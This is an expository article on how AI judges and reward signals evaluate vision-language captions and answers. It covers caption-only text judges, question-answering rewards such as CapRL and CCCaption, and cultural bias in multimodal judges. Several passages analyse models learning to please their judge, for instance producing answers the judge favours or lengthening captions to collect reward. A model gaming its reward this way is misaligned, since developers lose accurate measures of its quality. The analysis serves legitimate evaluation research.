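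Training on the pairs raised the model's average accuracy on three existing benchmarks from 62.7% to 70.8%. Accuracy also rose by about nine or ten percentage points on new questions about the same kinds of video as in training. But the same version of ChatGPT that had produced the preference data judged the answers to these new questions, again relying on GPT-4V's captions. Some of that gain could come from the model learning to give answers that this judge scores highly.

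The existing benchmarks used different reference answers and a later version of ChatGPT, so the model probably did become more accurate. But its measured accuracy on those benchmarks depended heavily on which version of ChatGPT judged the answers. The finished model averaged 82% with one version and 71% with another.

### Later systems

Other developers have reused LLaVA-Hound's verdicts. Wang, Zang and colleagues (*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, 2025) combined existing datasets into what they call a "human preference dataset" of about 236,000 entries. They used it to train UnifiedReward, the reward model that *CapRL++* found to favor overly short captions. All of the dataset's video-understanding entries, 17,000 pairs and 34,000 individual scores, come from LLaVA-Hound. More than a fifth of the dataset therefore consists of ChatGPT's verdicts, not human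 ones, on answers it had checked against GPT-4V's captions. Wang and colleagues then used UnifiedReward to choose preferred and rejected outputs for training further models.

*MSRL* also trained on some of LLaVA-Hound's pairs and tested its reward models on data from the same project. One of them chose the labeled winner 85.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for GPT-4o, which had not been trained for the task. If the test labels came from the same text judge, a high score may partly measure how well the reward model learned that judge's labeling patterns. GPT-4o's low score is only weak evidence of this, because it also scored no higher than 64% on the three other tests in the comparison.

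Several projects have built new text judges, and they treat details missing from the reference differently. For *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a language model split each reference caption into a list of events. A text judge then compared the list with captions written by the model under training. It counted events that the caption missed, events that it described incorrectly and events that were not on the list. Both incorrect and unlisted events counted as hallucinations. The total error was

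$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{missed} + \text{incorrect} + \text{unlisted}}{\text{events in the reference}}.$$

Suppose the reference lists ten events. One caption includes eight of them and nothing else, so its error is 0.2. Another includes all ten, plus three that happened but are not on the list, so its error is 0.3. The first caption gets the better score, even though the second includes the same eight events and five more that also happened.

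*SynPO* (2025) had a language model score a caption of a whole video against machine-written captions of its segments. One of its prompts instructs the judge to look mainly for inconsistencies and tolerate minor deviations, because the segment captions may contain mistakes. A detail that the segment captions omit does not contradict them, so a judge that followed this prompt closely would penalize fewer accurate details of this kind.

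Text judges have less room for error when the question has a definite answer. The judge in *VisionThink* (2025) receives a question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A review of 1,000 cases found no mistakes. The paper reports that current language models judge more accurately than vision-language models, hallucinate less and cost less to run.

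Human checks of a text judge can miss its mistakes when the people checking also see only the captions. For *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated 200 machine-written descriptions of videos. Like the judge, they read reference captions and did not watch the videos. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for visual content. These correlations show that the judge compared texts much as people do, but the students had no way to recognize true details that the references lacked.

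### What a judge without the image cannot know

Suppose two photographs have the caption "A man reads a newspaper on a bench", and in one of them a dog is asleep under the bench. If an answer mentions the dog, a text judge has the same evidence in both cases and cannot tell whether the answer is right. In the notation used earlier for preferences, with $c$ for the caption,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid I, c, x) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid c, x).$$

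Once the caption, question and answers are fixed, changing the image $I$ has no effect on the verdict. A better language model might interpret the caption more accurately, but it could not recover what the captioner left out.

A text judge can separate two answers only by using the caption or its own assumptions. If a caption mentions only a bride and groom outside a building, the judge's assumptions about weddings might lead it to rate a white dress as more plausible than a red one. A true description of a red dress could then be ranked lower.

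Judging from a caption can therefore go wrong in two ways:

| Detail in the answer | In the caption | Missing from the caption |
|---|---|---|
| True | The judge can confirm it | The judge may treat it as invented |
| False | The judge may reward a mistake it shares with the captioner | The judge may reject it correctly |

Captions can omit most of what happens in a video. *TEMPLE* (2025) compared handwritten lists of the events in 19 videos with captions by Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. The captions covered only 35% of the events, and about a quarter of the events they reported were wrong. A text judge that relied on such captions would lack evidence for the missing events and would sometimes reward false statements. The sample is small, and newer and larger models probably do better.

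In an example from *Describe Anything* (Lian, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the paper's own model described a man in a video as clasping his hands, opening them and gesturing as he spoke. The reference caption mentioned only his hair, his position, a black jacket and that he seemed to be reporting news. A text judge gave the description the lowest possible score for hallucination, with the stated reason that the gestures and expressions were not in the reference. Lian and colleagues write that these details were correct. One mismatch complicates the example, because the model described a denim shirt where the reference had a black jacket, but the judge did not give this as a reason.

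References written by people also have gaps. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO photographs. They checked the captions with CHAIR, a program that compares the objects in a caption with those in human annotations. They then inspected the supposed hallucinations by hand and found that more than 55% were false alarms.

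Some of these came from crude word matching, as when the program counted the orange in "orange juice" as a fruit. Others were objects that the annotators had not mentioned, such as a laptop's keyboard, a small traffic light or the table under an object. The 55% figure combines both causes, so it does not show the effect of the omissions alone.

Feng and colleagues also observe that human annotators often ignore the background, which Japanese participants described more fully than North Americans in the underwater scenes. If references rarely mention backgrounds, a judge that treats unmentioned details as errors will penalize accurate descriptions that focus more on the background.

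*Omni-Captioner* (2025) lists this problem among the limitations of its own evaluation, because a detail can be present in a video and absent from the reference. *CCCaption* (2026) warns that a model trained to imitate biased or incomplete references cannot produce good captions. Replacing imitation with a reward still leaves the model dependent on those references if the reward is based on them.

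### How unequal omissions become a preference

An invented example shows how a captioner's perceptual default can turn into a preference. Suppose a model gives two true answers for each of many photographs of families by rivers, and the answers are equally good apart from one detail. Answer A mentions that the father is holding a baby, and answer B mentions a bridge in the distance. The reference caption mentions the baby with probability $a$ and, independently, the bridge with probability $b$. The judge prefers the answer whose detail is in the caption, and chooses at random if the caption mentions both or neither.

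If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the possible cases are:

| The caption mentions | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the baby | 0.48 | A wins |
| Only the bridge | 0.08 | B wins |
| Both | 0.12 | Each wins half the time |
| Neither | 0.32 | Each wins half the time |

Answer A therefore wins 70% of the time. In general,

$$P(A \succ B) = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

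The judge's overall preference depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. If a captioner mentions babies and bridges equally often, the judge has no overall preference between the answers, even if the captions are very short and usually omit both details.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for LLaVA-Hound, DPO's optimum multiplies the model's original odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{8.5}$, or about 4,800. A model that originally gave both answers equally often would then give A about 4,800 times as often as B, even though both answers were true and the judge did not favor babies over bridges.

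If the photographs, answers and judge stayed the same but a different captioner mentioned the bridge 60% of the time and the baby 20% of the time, B would win 70% of the comparisons. Training would then multiply the odds in B's favor by 4,800.

The rates in this example are invented, but real captions do mention some kinds of things much more often than others. Like the earlier calculation, the factor of 4,800 describes the optimum and doesn't predict the result of real training. In real training, the model also has to apply what it learns from one picture to others, and many pairs contain a factual error that matters more than any difference in what the answers mention. A text judge may also accept a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention.

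Filtering the pairs could make the effect stronger. *video-SALMONN 2* excludes pairs whose error rates are close, and LLaVA-Hound drops questions when all the answers score on the same side of the threshold. If a developer removed every tie from the example, only the first two cases in the table would remain, and A would win 86% of the time (0.48 out of 0.56). The reward gap would roughly double, to 1.8. Researchers remove close pairs to save effort and reduce noise, but here the ties are the evidence that the two answers are equally good.

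### Whether longer captions solve the problem

Developers might address this by using more detailed captions. If every caption mentioned both the baby and the bridge, $a$ and $b$ would both be 1 and the preference would disappear. Zhang and colleagues also consider high-quality, detailed captions essential to their method.

There is good evidence that captions can be enough for many verdicts. *MSRL* tested its reward model on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges that covers general questions, hallucinations and reasoning, with GPT-5 descriptions in place of the images. The model chose the better answer 75.5% of the time from the descriptions alone. The best version of the same size scored 75.9% with the images, without pooling several verdicts. The two scores come from different stages of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of removing the images, but the captions must have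 preserved most of what the judge needed.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses captions for the narrower task of testing whether a model reports that an image is blank or unrelated to the question. The judge reads a caption of the image the model received, and the researchers checked its verdicts against 420 human labels. Even a short caption can establish that an image shows an invoice rather than a chest X-ray.

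These results are less reassuring about open-ended descriptions. VL-RewardBench tests whether a judge picks the better answer, and a judge could do well on it without being neutral between two true accounts of a scene. Longer captions make the judge more neutral only if they make the mention rates more equal. In the example, rates of 0.9 for the baby and 0.7 for the bridge would reduce A's win rate from 70% to 60%. But if the captioner used the extra space mostly for people, the rates might become 0.9 and 0.3, and A would win 80% of the time.

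Using several captions has a similarly uncertain effect. Suppose a developer collects five independent captions of each picture from people with the same habits, and the judge accepts any detail that at least one caption mentions. If each caption mentions the baby 60% of the time and the bridge 20% of the time, at least one of the five mentions the baby 99% of the time and the bridge 67% of the time. The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32. But if each caption's rates are 30% and 5%, the rates for five captions are 83% and 23%, and the difference grows from 25 points to 61.

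Another solution is to give the judge both the caption and the image, as Sun and colleagues did in 2023 and as *VCap* does. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) limits the caption's role further. Its judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. A true detail that appears only in the model's caption doesn't count as an error, and in one version of the reward it can count in the model's favor.

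This removes the penalty for correct details that the reference lacks, but the reference still influences what the judge looks for. The judge can record an omission if the reference mentions the baby and the model's caption does not. But if neither mentions the bridge, the model isn't penalized for leaving it out. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Pro Preview both wrote the reference captions and acted as the judge. It had also written the captions for the two million images on which the model was first trained, so the training captions, the references and the judgments all reflected one model's habits of description.

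## Rewarding captions by the questions they answer

A text judge uses a caption as evidence about an image. Developers have since begun to train captioning models with reinforcement learning, which requires a way to decide whether one accurate caption is better than another. *CapRL* proposes judging a caption by how well a language model that cannot see the image can use it to answer questions about the image. The paper presents this as more objective than asking a multimodal judge for a score.

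### From questions to a reward

Before training starts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, writes five multiple-choice questions with answers about each image. A much smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then answers each question several times with the image and several times without it. The developers keep the questions that the smaller model usually gets right with the image and usually gets wrong without it. This removes questions that can be answered with common sense, such as the color of a banana. About 75,000 images remained after this step.

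During training, the captioning model writes several captions of an image without seeing the questions. A text-only model reads one caption at a time and answers questions from it, with the options in a new order each time. The reward for a caption $c$ is the text model's accuracy over $N$ attempts:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c,q_k) = a_k\big].$$

Here $q_k$ is a question, $a_k$ is its correct answer and $M(c,q_k)$ is the text model's answer. Each term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so a caption that leads to six correct answers in eight attempts earns 0.75.

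Training then compares a group of captions of the same image. Each caption's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the model becomes more likely to write captions with positive advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so in a group of two captions, a reward difference of 0.1 would have the same effect as a difference of 0.8.

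Under its instructions, the text model may not use outside knowledge. In one example from the instructions, a caption mentions a child waving a British flag, and the question is what color the flag is. The correct response is that the caption does not provide the answer. A caption therefore gets no reward for a detail it leaves out because readers are expected to know it.

### What the training achieved

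The captioning model started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. To test it, the researchers again had a text-only model answer questions from its captions, this time using 11 existing benchmarks. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Captions written by | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | General images (MMStar) | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
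| The same model after CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

The small model matched one 24 times its size on a test that follows the same procedure as the reward. The test's answering model is also a tuned version of the one used in training. The result therefore shows that training achieved its objective, but not whether that objective was a good one.

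In a second experiment, which provides more independent evidence, the researchers trained new vision-language models on different sets of captions and compared their scores on 12 benchmarks. Replacing the captions in an existing dataset, DenseFusion, with CapRL's while keeping the same images raised the average score from 57.1 to 59.9. These benchmarks also consist largely of questions with definite answers, so they do not measure whether people would prefer the captions.

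*CapRL++* extends the method to video, where captions from a 4-billion-parameter model supported more correct answers (47.5%) than those from a 235-billion-parameter model (46.0%). On a benchmark that compares captions with a reference list of objects, the captions came to cover more of the listed objects (55%, up from 30%), but less of their content matched the reference (71%, down from 80%). Some of the unmatched content was correct but missing from the reference, and some was invented.

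*Re³Cap* (2026) states that reinforcement learning for captions still lags behind training on example captions. The results of *CapRL* suggest the opposite, at least when captions are evaluated by question answering.

### The question writer decides what is worth mentioning

The choice of questions affects which details the captions include. Suppose that a share $p$ of the questions concerns a certain kind of detail, and that the text model answers such a question correctly with probability $u$ if the caption contains the detail and $v$ if it doesn't. Adding the detail then raises the expected reward by $p(u-v)$, which is zero if no question concerns that kind of detail. If 20% of questions concern colors and 1% concern mood, and $u-v$ is the same for both, mentioning a color raises the expected reward 20 times as much as mentioning the mood.

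Because the captioning model never sees the questions, it has to learn what questions are usually about. It needs very few questions per image to do this. Across five benchmarks, training with one question per image raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 48.0%, and training with three raised it only to 48.5%. The model seems to learn a general way of describing images, which it then applies well beyond the training images. *CapRL* used the finished model to caption 5 million images as training data for other models.

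The papers publish only a few examples of questions:

| Where the example appears | What the question asks |
|---|---|
| *CapRL*, instructions for writing questions | The main color of a kayak; the most accurate method in a set of published results |
| *CapRL*, instructions for answering | The color of a dog; the color of a flag |
| *CapRL++*, description of the method | The color of a frisbee; the object in a woman's left hand; the time at which a man first opens a blue door |

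These questions are about objects, colors, times and written information. None is about the mood of a scene, how the people in it are related or what the event means to them. *CapRL++* lists a wider range of topics for its general video questions, including actions, scenes and relationships between objects, so some social questions may be included. Neither paper reports how many questions there are of each type, so the examples are only a rough guide.

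The filter probably also removes some questions of interpretation. Suppose a question asks whether a couple on a bench look affectionate or tense. If the small model guesses "affectionate" without the image, the filter drops the question as too easy. If the answer is debatable, the small model may disagree with the large one even with the image, in which case the filter also drops the question. The remaining questions are mostly those on which two models from one developer agree.

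To reduce the bias of relying on one question writer, *CapRL++* uses two models from different companies, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash. This helps if their questions cover different things, but if both sets of questions are mostly about colors and objects, the reward keeps the same emphasis.

### Scoring completeness and correctness

*CCCaption* criticizes the original method on two grounds. A single question writer covers too little of the image, and a caption can invent anything that no question happens to test. The paper therefore scores two properties. If $B_x$ is the set of basic facts in image $x$ and $B_y$ is the set of facts that caption $y$ states, then

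$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}.$$

Completeness is the share of the image's facts that the caption covers, and correctness is the share of the caption's facts that the image supports. If an image contained 20 facts and a caption stated 10, of which 8 were true, the caption's completeness would be 40% and its correctness 80%.

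Nobody can list all the facts in an image, so the training uses substitutes. For completeness, four vision-language models write about ten questions per image, and the score is the share that a judge can answer from the caption. For correctness, a model splits the caption into separate claims and rates each one against the image. The total reward is

$$R = 0.05\,R_{\text{completeness}} + 0.95\,R_{\text{correctness}}.$$

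Correctness receives most of the weight because invented details are comparatively rare, so it would otherwise have little influence. Both parts are necessary because a model can avoid mistakes by saying less. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, captions of images containing text became slightly more accurate, but the share of questions they could answer fell from 50% to 40%.

The evidence on invented details supports the criticism of CapRL, though the differences are small. CapRL's captions scored 66.9 for correctness, compared with 67.8 for the model it started from. CCCaption's own model improved from 70.2 to 70.6. Qwen3-VL-2B, which judged correctness, was also the model the researchers were training, so it may have missed mistakes that both versions made.

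To make the questions more varied, *CCCaption* measures how much similarity varies between pairs of questions. This is an odd measure of breadth, because ten questions that were all equally different from one another would score zero, while two clusters of near-duplicates could score well. It also doesn't measure whether any question concerns feelings or social meaning.

*CCCaption* presents completeness and correctness as objective, in contrast to human captions, which reflect annotators' preferences and expertise. But its summary defines completeness as covering all *salient* facts, while its formula gives every fact equal weight. The four models' questions determine which facts count as salient, so the method replaces the annotators' choice of facts with the models' choice, which may be broader.

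### A reference caption as a sample of the facts

*VCap* similarly criticizes question-based rewards because question writers favor prominent facts that are easy to ask about. Its judge instead sees the image together with a reference caption. If the new caption lacks something in the reference, the judge checks the image before counting an omission. The judge also uses the image to decide which caption is right when the two conflict.

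The paper argues that even a short reference can push a model toward a complete description. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, the reference mentions $m$ of them at random, and the new caption states $c$ of them correctly. The probability that the new caption covers everything in the reference is

$$P = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}.$$

If an image contains 20 facts and the reference includes three of them, a caption with ten correct facts has an 11% chance of covering all three. With 18 correct facts, the chance is 72%. The captioning model can't predict which facts the reference will include, so the safest strategy is to state every fact in the image.

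This argument depends on the reference mentioning facts at random, but real captions mention some kinds of things, such as people, far more often than others. In VCap, Qwen3-VL-8B generated the references for its own training, and the trained model generated them for a second round. The references would therefore rarely include details that this model tends not to mention. Removing the references lowered the average score on one caption benchmark from 81.5 to 77.7, about where it had been before training, while removing the image lowered it only to 81.0.

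The judge's instructions also tell it to pay more attention to main subjects, their number, color and type, actions and important spatial relations than to "background minutiae", and they ask for a caption that covers all objects in detail. The reward adds the judge's three scores with weights of 0.05 for correctness, 0.04 for completeness and 0.01 for text quality. Conciseness is one of several parts of text quality, so it can add very little to a caption's reward.

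After two rounds of training, VCap's image captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for four rival models. People then checked alleged omissions and errors in captions of 500 images, and VCap had the best average rank. But its captions had 4,137 confirmed omissions, only 4% fewer than Seed 2.0 Pro's captions, which were a third as long. VCap also had more confirmed errors, 494 compared with 442.

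The reward agreed with the human ranking in 61% of comparisons, counting ties as agreement, while the paper puts chance at 50%. The human ranking was based on omissions and errors, which the reward also measures, so this agreement does not show that people prefer 1,500-word descriptions of photographs.

### A short caption against a list

*CapRL* includes a caption of a photograph in which a man in naval uniform and a woman in a vintage green dress hold hands on a bench, with a large British flag behind them. Two invented captions of this photograph show what the reward favors:

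- **Short caption:** A couple dressed for a wartime commemoration hold hands in front of a British flag.
- **List:** A man and a woman sit on a wooden bench. She has blonde hair, sunglasses and a green dress. He has a dark blue uniform and a cap. Behind them is a red, white and blue flag.

Suppose the question writer asks five questions in the style of the published examples, and the text model fails whenever the caption lacks the answer:

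| Question | Short caption | List |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are in the picture? | Correct | Correct |
| What are they sitting on? | Wrong | Correct |
| What color is the woman's dress? | Wrong | Correct |
| What is the woman wearing over her eyes? | Wrong | Correct |
| What colors are in the flag? | Wrong | Correct |

The list earns 1.0 and the short caption 0.2, although only the short caption explains why the couple are dressed this way and mentions that they are holding hands. If questions about the occasion and the couple's affection replaced two of the last four, both captions would earn 0.6. Replacing a third question in the same way would put the short caption ahead. The captions and the picture would be the same, so the ranking depends on what the question writer finds interesting.

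Under *CCCaption*'s formula, which caption scores higher depends on how accurate the list is. If every claim in the short caption is true, its reward is $0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.96$. The list scores 1.0 if it contains no errors, but less than the short caption if more than about 4% of its claims are false. A heavy weight on correctness can therefore favor a short caption because it avoids false claims, not because it conveys the point of the scene.

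CapRL's actual caption of the photograph has 11 numbered headings. It gives the flag's colors twice and mentions the held hands at the end of an entry about the woman's clothes. It also calls the scene serene and suggests a commemorative event, so training has not eliminated interpretation. The reward doesn't penalize such remarks, so they can persist through training. A caption that included every detail as well as the point of the scene would score at least as well as the list, but the reward doesn't favor putting the point first or leaving the rest out.

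### The case for exhaustive captions and its cost

These methods all treat a good description as an exhaustive one, made of facts that a judge can check separately. Other recent work takes a similar view. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write scoring criteria based partly on where captions from several vision-language models agree. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides video captions into single visual claims and sorts them by category. *Re³Cap* looks for omissions and inventions by comparing text retrieved using the image with text retrieved using the caption.

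One reason for this default is that separate claims are easier to check than a general impression, and checking them can reduce invented details. VCap raised its model's score on one measure of factual accuracy from 76 to 86. Detailed captions are also useful when the image can't be seen and any part of it may be needed, whether by a blind person or for training a model on captions. For example, a summary of a chart doesn't help someone who needs a figure it leaves out. Exhaustive captions could also reduce the unequal omissions discussed earlier.

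The main drawback of these rewards is that they give little credit for brevity, emphasis or interpretation. *CapRL++* does penalize length, but only above 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Its developers added the penalty because the model kept writing longer captions to cover more possible questions. The penalty stops captions from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't reward the model for describing a simple scene in one sentence. *CCCaption* calls one rival caption "nitpicking" for details such as the matte surface of a gray cylinder, so its researchers recognize that a description can contain too much, but their reward has no term that penalizes excess detail.

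Emphasis is hard to score by the questions a caption answers, because the order of the facts doesn't change the answers. Moving the held hands from the middle of a caption to its opening changes what a reader notices but adds no new facts. A reward that only counts facts would miss the difference between the Canadian and Japanese opening sentences about the underwater scenes if the full descriptions contained the same facts.

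*CapRL*, *CapRL++*, *CCCaption* and *VCap* report no tests across cultures, so it is only an inference that their rewards favor some cultures' ways of describing, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. VCap's instruction to prefer main subjects to background details resembles the North American pattern in the underwater experiments. Rewarding completeness could instead help the Japanese describers, but they would get no credit for noticing emotions if the questions were about color and number.

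Researchers could test this by asking many people in Japan and Canada to write questions about the same photographs, then scoring the same captions with each group's questions. If the two sets of questions consistently favored different captions, the reward would depend on the culture of the people asking.

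## What judges that see the image count as good

A judge that sees the image can check details that a caption leaves out, but many judges use the image less than expected. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. They then replaced each image with a black one or an unrelated picture and had the models score the same answers again. They had designed the questions to require the image, so a reliable judge should have lowered its scores sharply.

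They report each drop as a share of the largest drop possible. For an answer that first scored 9, the average shares correspond to these new scores:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Average of all judges | 6.7 | 4.9 |

When Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged answers for Qwen3-VL's training, it also had a reference answer, which it did not have in this test. Those verdicts were probably better founded than a score of 8.3 for a black image suggests, but they may have depended more on the reference than on the image.

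Stronger judges may solve this problem, as Gemini 3 Pro nearly did. But even a judge that sees everything in a picture needs a standard for what is better, and people's standards differ.

### Agreement on content, disagreement on merit

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this with VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 images. Each image comes with a question about how good, appropriate or desirable something in it is. The images show food, fashion or architecture, such as a celebratory meal. Half are American, and the other half are mainland Chinese counterparts. One difference the researchers had in mind is that Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while mainland Chinese people associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

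Five American and five Chinese annotators answered every question on a scale from 1 to 5 and placed each image on a scale from Chinese (−2) to American (+2). The two groups agreed closely about which culture an image showed. The American images averaged +1.6 among the American annotators and +1.7 among the Chinese ones, and the Chinese images averaged −1.5 and −1.7.

The Americans and the Chinese disagreed about how good things were. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12, and the ratings differed by 1.77 points on average. For Chinese food the difference was 2.89 points out of a possible 4. Carelessness can't explain this, because people within each group agreed well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese.

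This default is almost purely evaluative. Both groups recognized what the image showed, so seeing it more accurately would not help a judge decide which group to follow.

### Judges that seldom give low scores

Lee and colleagues had six models answer the same questions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout came from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each model rated every image under ten versions of the prompt, for a total of 37,560 ratings. The researchers compared these with the average rating of each reference pool, meaning each group of people whose ratings serve as the standard. The models' average errors, in points, were:

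| Images | Error against the U.S. pool | Error against the Chinese pool |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

These judges did not simply apply American standards, which would have put them closer to the U.S. pool throughout. They were closer to it only on American images, and by a small margin. On Chinese images, their errors against the U.S. pool were almost twice as large as their errors against the Chinese pool.

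Much of this pattern comes from the models rarely giving low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 images that the U.S. pool rated 2 or lower, the models gave a 1 or a 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

A judge that avoids giving low scores ends up closer to whichever group likes the picture more. The U.S. pool rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and the Chinese pool rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. The two pools' ratings differed by an average of 1.38 points on American images and 2.16 on Chinese ones. These figures imply that the Chinese pool rated the Chinese images at least about 1.7 points higher than the U.S. pool did, and that the U.S. pool rated the American images at least about 0.9 points higher than the Chinese pool did.

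The models gave the Chinese images an average score of 3.84 and the American images an average only 0.16 higher. A judge that gave every picture a 4 without looking at it could produce a similar table of errors. It would agree more often with people who liked the pictures, even though its standard would be neither American nor Chinese.

### Is there also a tilt?

Lee and colleagues argue that the models have two separate faults. They call the shortage of low scores a calibration failure. The other fault, which they call an orientation failure, is a tilt towards one group's norms that remains after a prompt restores some of the low scores.

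The tilt is measured on a scale where −1 is the Chinese pool's average rating and +1 is the U.S. pool's. Under the original prompts, the models averaged −0.35 on Chinese images. If the Chinese pool gave a dish 4 and the U.S. pool gave it 2, −0.35 would correspond to a rating of 3.35. When the prompt told the models to answer as an American, the average moved to −0.20, or 3.2 for the same dish. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13.

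The researchers take the remaining −0.20 as evidence of a separate tilt, but the American persona had not corrected the judges' use of the scale. On images that the U.S. pool rated 2 or lower, even the most effective American persona produced ratings that low only 22% to 27% of the time. The remaining tilt could therefore reflect the same tendency to avoid low ratings.

Correlations are better evidence of a separate tilt because they don't change when every rating rises by a point or all the differences shrink equally. All six models' ratings correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's than with the U.S. pool's. This suggests that the models also ordered the pictures somewhat more like the Chinese annotators did, although a scale compressed only at the low end could still affect the result.

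A preference for internationally shared taste does not explain the tilt either. The annotators had also rated how likely someone from the other culture was to understand their answer. On Chinese images with low ratings, the tilt was −0.44, slightly stronger than the −0.38 on those with high ratings.

### Personas, examples and origin

Matching the persona to the culture of the image lowered the average error against that culture's pool from 1.09 to 0.81. Adding details such as an age and favorite social media apps, or switching the prompt between English and Chinese, made almost no further difference.

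No combination of model and prompt accurately reproduced American ratings of Chinese images. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, with an American persona and a prompt in Chinese, but missed by 1.26 points on average. The smallest error for the Chinese pool's ratings of the same images was 0.68.

Lee and colleagues then added examples to the prompts. Each prompt included five other images with the ratings that one pool had given them, one image for each rating from 1 to 5. They tried all four combinations of American or Chinese raters with American or Chinese images.

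The examples worsened the tilt, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. On Chinese images, the share of 1s and 2s stayed between 11% and 13%, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. For a given kind of image, the results were nearly the same whether the raters in the examples were American or Chinese.

The choice of examples may explain part of this failure. Every set contained each rating once, so its average was always 3, whichever pool the ratings came from. The sets could show that Americans sometimes gave a 1, but not that they usually gave Chinese images low ratings. A random sample of the U.S. pool's ratings might have taught the models more.

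A model's country of origin had little effect on which annotators it agreed with, so a developer could not get a judge with American tastes by choosing an American model. On Chinese images, both American and Chinese models were closer to the Chinese annotators. The American models' average error was 1.00 against the Chinese pool and 1.74 against the U.S. pool. The Chinese models leaned slightly further toward the Chinese pool, with errors of 0.88 and 1.92. Over all images, origin shifted the balance between the two errors by about 0.10 points, and an analysis based on correlations found no significant effect.

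### Ten raters and a set of generated images

The researchers selected items they expected to divide the two groups. They rejected a navy suit at a law firm because its suitability is a matter of convention in both countries, and a cup of instant noodles because both groups rated it alike. The correlation of −0.12 therefore does not measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree about ordinary pictures. Even in this selection, both groups gave 227 of the 626 images an average rating of 4 or more.

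Five people also cannot represent a country. All ten annotators were between 24 and 30, were recruited through university-affiliated social media groups and knew both cultures well. Lee and colleagues think this familiarity probably made the two groups of annotators more alike than people who know only one culture would be.

Gemini 3 Pro Image generated all 626 images, with the same settings for both members of a pair. This kept differences in lighting and composition from influencing the ratings. The judges might still have rated polished synthetic pictures unusually high, so the researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. The two pools again disagreed, with a correlation of 0.06, the same as for the generated versions of those images.

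On the Chinese photographs, however, the judges' ratings were closer to the Chinese pool by 0.18 points, down from 0.44 on the generated versions. On the American photographs, they were closer to the U.S. pool by a larger margin, 0.39 points. This fits judges that tend to agree with whichever pool likes the picture more, and it makes a general tilt towards the Chinese raters less likely. With only 30 pairs, neither number is precise.

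A judge that is uniformly too generous does no harm in preference training, which uses only the differences between scores. But if a person would give one picture a 2 and another a 4, and the judge gives both a 4, that person's preference disappears from the data. In VOIR DIRE, the Americans' strong preference for American scenes and the Chinese annotators' milder preference for Chinese ones both shrank to a difference of 0.16. Averaging the two pools would hide this, and Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately.

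The questions were also about the things in the pictures, not descriptions of them, so the results do not show whether the same judges would prefer a caption to start with the people or the setting.

### The same verdict in 25 languages

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark in which judges compare descriptions. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and answers in existing English preference pairs about images into 24 other languages. The main set contains about 31,000 pairs. They measured how often 22 models picked the labeled winner in each language.

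Both answers in one pair describe a dog tied to a bench by an orange leash. The second also mentions an inscription on the bench reading "WATSON BOWL", which is labeled as invented. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the first answer in English. In French it chose the second and praised it for identifying the inscription.

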